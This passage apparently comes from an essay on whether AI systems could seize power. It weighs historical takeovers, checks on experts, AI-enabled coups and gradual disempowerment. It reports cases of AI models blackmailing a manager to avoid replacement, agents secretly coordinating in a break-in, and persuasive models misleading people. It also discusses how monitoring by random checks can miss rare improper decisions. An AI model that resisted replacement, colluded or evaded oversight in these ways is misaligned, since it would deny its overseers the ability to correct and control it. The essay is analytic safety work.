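Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked at people who seized power from outside. He was arguing against the idea that an AI system would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. His examples are two Spaniards and a Portuguese commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered large or valuable territories in the early sixteenth century with small forces:

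| | Early European force | Later European force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico | About 500 men (1519) | About 1,000 (1521) | Captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru | 168 men (1532) | More than 1,000 | Captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but Inca resistance lasted until 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | About 460 men (1507) | About 1,700 (1510) | Captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515 |

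Cortés was himself a disobedient agent. The governor of Cuba had put him in charge of the expedition and then tried to stop him from leaving. By the end of 1519, Cortés had reached Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps 200,000 people, and was holding its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In March 1520 the governor sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés defeated them in May with fewer than 300 Spaniards and persuaded most of the survivors to join him. The Aztecs drove him out of the city at the end of June. He returned the next year with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies.

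In Peru, the emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother when Pizarro invited him to a meeting in November 1532. Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa's largely unarmed attendants, took him prisoner and gave orders through him for months. He then executed Atahualpa and ruled through other Incas.

Kokotajlo notes that the Europeans had better weapons, armour and ships, but not by enough to make them invincible. Albuquerque sometimes faced enemies with more cannon than he had. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would also have needed the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. The Europeans knew when they could break a promise and how to win allies. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave the same year, he described military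 takeover as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next fight.

Kokotajlo suggests by analogy that an AI system could take over without miraculous technology. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

### Allies, disease and reinforcements

Many historians now reject the idea that a few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztecs. Oxford University Press's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts the Spanish share of the besieging army at less than 1%. Most of the others were Nahuas, the main people of central Mexico, and many had been subjects of the empire they were attacking. At the end of June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them at the city's main temple. Tens of thousands of the besiegers then went home, but they came back in July, when the defenders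 were losing. They behaved much like officers in a coup, who join the side they expect to win.

The historian Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. Dyck (2024) reports in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that Restall has since had doubts about the phrase "native allies", because local leaders were often the ones who sought the alliance. Restall also considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky, according to a HistoryNet review of his later work.

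If Restall is right, Cortés's cunning does little to explain the fall of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo thinks this would strengthen his argument, since an AI system could also succeed without being especially cunning. But if luck and local wars decided the outcome, the conquest is poor evidence that superior ability brings power.

Disease also killed many of the defenders. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, and it killed Moctezuma's successor that year. It helps explain why Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, but not how Cortés got into the city and took Moctezuma hostage months before it arrived. In Peru an epidemic had struck before Pizarro captured Atahualpa.

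After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He dropped that limit after reading three long histories, and he points out that plague played no part in Albuquerque's victories. But Albuquerque took ports, while the Spaniards came to rule whole regions whose populations were collapsing. So his success doesn't show that a small force could have taken over whole regions with healthy populations.

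Lakeman (2025) notes in *Conquest of the Incas* that both Spanish forces also grew to more than 1,000 men. Kokotajlo is right that this was far from Spain's full strength, but ships kept bringing men, horses and weapons, so the Spaniards could recover from defeats. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements. More Spaniards came, and he failed to retake the capital, Cuzco.

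Kokotajlo argues that he didn't pick only the successes, because few similar expeditions failed. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered the Americas and starved. Some of these parties had experienced leaders. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains, took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He died there, and his expedition lost about half of its men and conquered nothing lasting.

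Strong states in Asia also resisted the Portuguese. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states. The conquistadors' experience and weapons seem to have helped them most where they found a divided empire whose ruler they could capture.

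After Tenochtitlan fell, the Spaniards still did not control Mexico. According to Oxford University Press, two Indigenous city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were in a good position to dominate the region, and wars of conquest continued for another 26 years. The Spanish eventually took control, breaking their agreements with the allies who had helped them remove the only local power strong enough to stop them.

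None of the three commanders kept his power. A royal judge suspended Cortés as governor in 1526, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Albuquerque learned shortly before his death in 1515 that the king had replaced him. But the Spanish crown ruled Mexico and Peru for about three centuries, and Portugal held Goa until 1961.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company, given a royal charter in 1600, was a trading business that depended on the permission of Indian rulers for most of its first 150 years. In June 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Clive had already made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting at Plassey. Wealthy Bengali bankers supported the plot.

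The company made Mir Jafar ruler and replaced him three years later, when he couldn't pay what he had promised. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the company had recently helped to defeat, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company could then use Indian taxes to pay Indian soldiers to conquer more of India.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, presents the company as a template for AI systems that people introduce to improve trade, logistics or finance. Such systems could gain practical control without a dramatic coup as people came to depend on them. The comparison fits Christiano's scenario well, since the company gained much of its power through services, debts and agreements that individual Indian leaders had reason to accept.

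The British government had much more control over the company than Indian rulers did. In 1773 Parliament lent the company money to save it from bankruptcy and supervised it more closely. Later laws put ministers in charge of its political decisions and ended its trade. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown. The company had an army of more than 200,000 men, but its directors only petitioned against the change. They lived in London under British law, and the company could not have held India against the British state.

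To Parliament, the company was an agent that had become too powerful but could still be controlled. Bengal's rulers had lost control for good, and Indians did not regain it until 1947. The company's staff were no less capable when they faced Parliament than when they faced Bengal's rulers.

### Individuals, societies and many copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel distinguishes the power of individuals from the power of societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, which helped it build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ predicts a person's income only modestly but is strongly associated with the success of nations. The national IQ figures are weak evidence, since many come from small, unrepresentative samples, and rich countries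 can raise test scores through better schooling and nutrition.

Ability might count for more in groups because good and bad luck partly cancel out within each group. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.27, the brighter person had only about a 65% chance of ranking above the average one in leadership. If we instead compare the average standing of two groups of *n* people, with the same gap in intelligence between them, the brighter group's expected lead is still 0.54, but the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.36 to 1.36/√n. A brighter group of ten therefore comes out ahead about 90% of the time, and a brighter group of 100 almost always does.

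A society's competence depends on how well its members cooperate, as well as on their average ability. Kokotajlo's reasoning fits Patel's distinction. He thinks it unlikely that one small part of Europe happened to produce three exceptional commanders at once, so he looks for advantages they shared, such as ships, weapons and lessons from earlier conquests. The commanders drew on what their societies had accumulated, and those societies kept most of the gains.

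Copies of an AI system working together would resemble a firm or a society more than a single adviser. They could divide up work, share what they learned and act in many places at once. This makes the examples of brilliant individuals who never gained power less reassuring. But copies would also tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations, so their errors would not cancel out as different people's errors can. They also might not share goals once they had different tasks and information.

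Of these comparisons, the East India Company seems closest to a large group of cooperating AI systems that earn money and provide services. But the company had a home country, ships and soldiers beyond the reach of Bengal's rulers, whereas AI systems depend on computers and electricity that people control. As long as people can withdraw these, they are more like Parliament than like Bengal's rulers. That would change if AI systems gained their own revenue and armed protection, or if enough people came to depend on them and refused to help shut them down.

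## Whether the checks on human experts would hold for AI systems

Able people who came close to power usually faced one of five obstacles. Each obstacle depends on a condition that AI could remove or, in some cases, strengthen.

| Check | What it needs | A case where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The right to dismiss, and someone to take over the work | Governor Rockefeller ended Robert Moses's career in 1968 |
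| Rival experts | Another expert with different aims or views | Other physicists built the hydrogen bomb that Oppenheimer had advised against |
| Need for cooperation | People who are able to refuse | Berlin's workers and officials defeated Kapp in 1920 |
| Legitimacy | A public that cares who is entitled to rule | Technocracy Inc.'s engineers never gained office |
| Limited time and numbers | Experts who are scarce and slow to train | Military governments in 1961 gave most cabinet posts to civilians |

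### Dismissing an AI system

An employer can dismiss an AI system more easily than it could dismiss most officials. No law protects the system from dismissal, and several companies sell similar ones, so a firm can often switch. Popularity can delay a dismissal, as it did for Moses in 1934. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

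An AI system becomes harder to dismiss once the people who used to do its work have gone. Suppose a tax office buys an AI system to assess returns but keeps its 500 assessors for a year. Switching the system off during that year might cost 1 million. After the assessors leave, switching it off would mean spending 60 million to recruit and train new ones. An office head who considers only money would then tolerate any fault that does less than 60 million of damage.

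*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that skills can disappear even before machines take over a task. When people expect a task to be automated, firms have less reason to train staff for it and workers have less reason to learn it.

The tax office could replace its AI system with a competitor's instead of rehiring its assessors, so it could still overrule the system without much difficulty. But developers train their systems in similar ways, so the replacement might have the same fault. Competition also helps a government replace one AI system much more than it helps it stop relying on AI altogether.

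The threat of dismissal may also affect AI systems differently from officials, who often obey to keep their jobs. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations in which AI models misbehaved after learning that they were about to be replaced. In one, by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), a model working for a fictional company read emails revealing that the manager who planned to replace it was having an affair. Several leading models threatened to expose him in about 80% of runs or more.

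The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. J. Edgar Hoover's files gave presidents a similar reason to keep him on. But an employer can switch off software without warning, before it has time to bargain.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

Politicians have often controlled one expert by listening to another, and people could do the same with AI. A bank might pay for one company's AI system to check the work of another company's system for fraud. Such a reviewer doesn't get bored and can read every document. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also mention using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

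A reviewer has to find out what the other system is doing, and Rauba and colleagues think this will often take a lot of resources. They discuss teams in which one AI agent hands out tasks to others. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so it may have read things its supervisor hasn't. Its aims are encoded in a vast set of numbers that are hard to interpret. It may also explain a decision without revealing the reasoning that led to it.

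The reviewer must also be willing to report what it finds. A second expert who leans the same way as the first adds little, and two copies of one model probably lean the same way on almost everything. Suppose 100 people join a plot, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If 100 copies of one AI system all make the same choice, the plot stays secret 95% of the time. Real copies would fall somewhere between identical and independent choices, because their outputs vary and they have different information. Similarity could also work in people's favour, because if developers built a system that reliably reported plots, nearly every copy would report them.

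According to Bales, different AI systems would combine against people only if they could reason well enough to cooperate. They would also compare what humans could offer them with what other AI systems could, and they might have better ways of making agreements with one another than with people. Humans currently have a good deal to offer because they control the computers and the electricity. Bales adds that some AI systems might care about people and build safeguards against systems that don't.

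Experiments have found that AI agents working in teams are often bad at checking one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave agents software and consulting tasks to learn why teams can behave less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. Human committees fail in much the same way, and making one member responsible is a familiar remedy for them too.

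Rival agents with different loyalties may watch one another more closely, but they can also waste resources their users share. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four situations in which users shared a resource. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

Agents can coordinate when their developer doesn't want them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other and taken part in a break-in at another company in July. Those agents all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether competitors' systems would do the same. But it is a good reason to choose reviewers from a different developer and keep them from communicating with the systems they review.

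### Coups without soldiers

A coup needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to pass them on and technicians to keep the lights on, and any of these people may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could do these jobs instead. A very small group, or even one person, might then seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

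- A head of state could staff the army and government with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly build such loyalty into systems that the army and others later use.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems for a time, and use them to plan a coup, hack into networks or design weapons.

Officers in an ordinary coup have to guess which side will win, but a coup carried out by machines that simply obey one person would not depend on such guesses. During the 1981 coup attempt in Spain, King Juan Carlos telephoned military commanders to keep them from joining. Calls like these would achieve nothing against an army of such machines.

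AI could also make refusal more dependable. Soldiers who disobey risk prison or death, and each wants to know what the others will do before refusing. If developers trained military systems to reject unlawful orders, every copy could reject them at once. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against obeying unlawful orders, along with tests for secret loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems.

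These protections are only as strong as the control over who trains the systems. Someone who controlled a model might replace it on every machine in an army overnight, which is far faster than anyone could change the consciences of 100,000 soldiers. For now, armies consist mostly of people, and people also run the power stations and repair the data centres that AI needs.

Coups of this kind would put people rather than AI in power, but a reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would still make an AI takeover easier. Plotters would have to trust the AI systems that seized power for them, since they could not easily use humans to control those systems at the same time. A disloyal system could then keep the power for itself. The reader adds that if the systems did hand power to the plotters, that would be a sign they do what people tell them.

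### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. For over a century, about 60% of America's national income has gone to workers. If AI did most of that work, wages would shrink, and strikes and boycotts would lose much of their force. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

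Humans could lose power to AI systems even if no system seeks it. Each firm or ministry hands over work because AI does it better or more cheaply, and the companies that profit can spend some of the money on political influence. People would agree to most of these steps, so the process doesn't fit the usual idea of a takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could become irreversible.

Oil-dependent countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments also need little from taxpayers. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Even an oil state needs people to staff its army and government offices, so it is a milder case than the one Kulveit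 and colleagues fear.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Public anger over lost jobs, for instance, could lead governments to restrict AI long before it replaces most workers.

Much depends on whether competition rewards or punishes human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict oversight to lose to firms that give AI more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which was cautious, has done well, while Uber, which had a lax safety culture, sold its self-driving unit.

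The car example favours Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because a crash is easy to see and to blame on the car's maker. Mistakes in hiring or lending are harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that when a person must approve every decision, usually either that person starts approving them without real scrutiny or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. They propose auditing and monitoring AI systems instead, and predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of such work.

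In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company keeps formal authority over all of it. Claude's share of real authority depends on how often the supervisors know enough to choose differently, which the 26% figure doesn't measure.

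### Giving a machine a minister's title

An AI system that gave orders in its own name would face Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?" Many people say they would accept an algorithm in government. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their parliament with an algorithm. About 51% of the Europeans supported the idea, including 66% of Spaniards, but 69% of the British respondents opposed it. As in surveys about technocrats, the question didn't specify what the new decision-makers would decide.

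In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would make government contracts "100 percent free from corruption". However, the presidential decree that appointed Rama's government also made him directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes.

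IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee contracts. By then, prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging contracts and taking bribes, though they were not investigating the contract to develop Diella itself. The scandal overshadowed the first anniversary of Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

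Diella still had its title in November 2026. That month, its avatar appeared in a video at Rama's request to present a plan for centralised government purchasing. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that, according to the video, Diella had handled more than 3 million exchanges with citizens and helped issue over 160,000 documents. Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for the new purchasing system (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

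Diella has a title and a large workload but no visible power over Rama, who decides what it does. Nobody has had to obey it, so it is a poor test of whether people would obey an AI ruler. A better test would be a company losing a contract because of Diella's assessment, and the company's lawyers would probably direct their complaint at the government.

An AI system might not need legitimacy of its own if it could act through someone who had it, as Pizarro did through a captive emperor. A prime minister who approved whatever an AI adviser drafted would keep the voters' consent while losing real authority. The voters could replace the prime minister, but the successor might use the same adviser.

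### Can AI persuade people against their interests?

AI might also persuade people to accept its authority. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticize many tests of AI persuasion because the participants had little or nothing to lose. In one test, the most an AI system could persuade people to give up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

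*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) used a better test, in which people taking a quiz earned money for correct answers while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. They followed the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68% of the time and human partners about 60% of the time, although the humans earned bonuses for succeeding. The model was also more persuasive than human partners when arguing for wrong answers, which reduced people's earnings.

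This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor but does not refute them. The human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than trained negotiators. The people they misled also believed they were choosing the right answer, which is different from knowingly giving up something valuable.

Political opinions are harder to change than quiz answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it considerably more effective, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. People risk nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have obeyed the model.

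### More experts, but uneven judgement

Human experts take years to train, and a government that needs more of them has to find them, but developers can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had first proved in the 1990s. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote the computer-checked version in 11 days under one researcher. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture was a major open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems.

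The same generation of models did worse at ordinary research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious weakness in a system that reviews other people's decisions.

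A likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so agents can keep trying until each step is right. No program can check whether a finding matters or whether a coalition is about to collapse. Governing depends far more on such judgements, so even a large number of agents that excel at mathematics might not govern well. But models have improved quickly at other tasks, and their weaknesses in 2026 may not last.

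Extra ability may also bring little benefit where chance plays a large part. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting events such as elections. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this has an average score of

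0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A forecaster who gives it a 60% chance averages 0.22, only slightly worse. Nobody can do better than 0.21 without information that changes the odds. But an AI system with access to more data might have such information, and could then do better than 0.21.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, still outperformed the best AI model on its ForecastBench test, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 (lower scores are better). The institute expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people, and especially not teams of them, so a tie would not refute their prediction.

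The number of AI experts also affects how well people can supervise them. An inspector who can examine 20 decisions a day may have been enough for a small office, but an AI system might make 20,000. Random checks still catch common faults, as long as the inspector can recognise them. If 1% of the decisions are improper, the inspector has an 18% chance of choosing at least one on any given day and a 98% chance over 20 working days. These chances would be almost the same if the system made a million decisions a day.

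Checks are less likely to catch improper decisions when they are rare. If only one of the 20,000 decisions is improper, the chance of checking it that day is one in a thousand. That may be acceptable for a wrong tax bill, but the improper decision could also be an order to the army.
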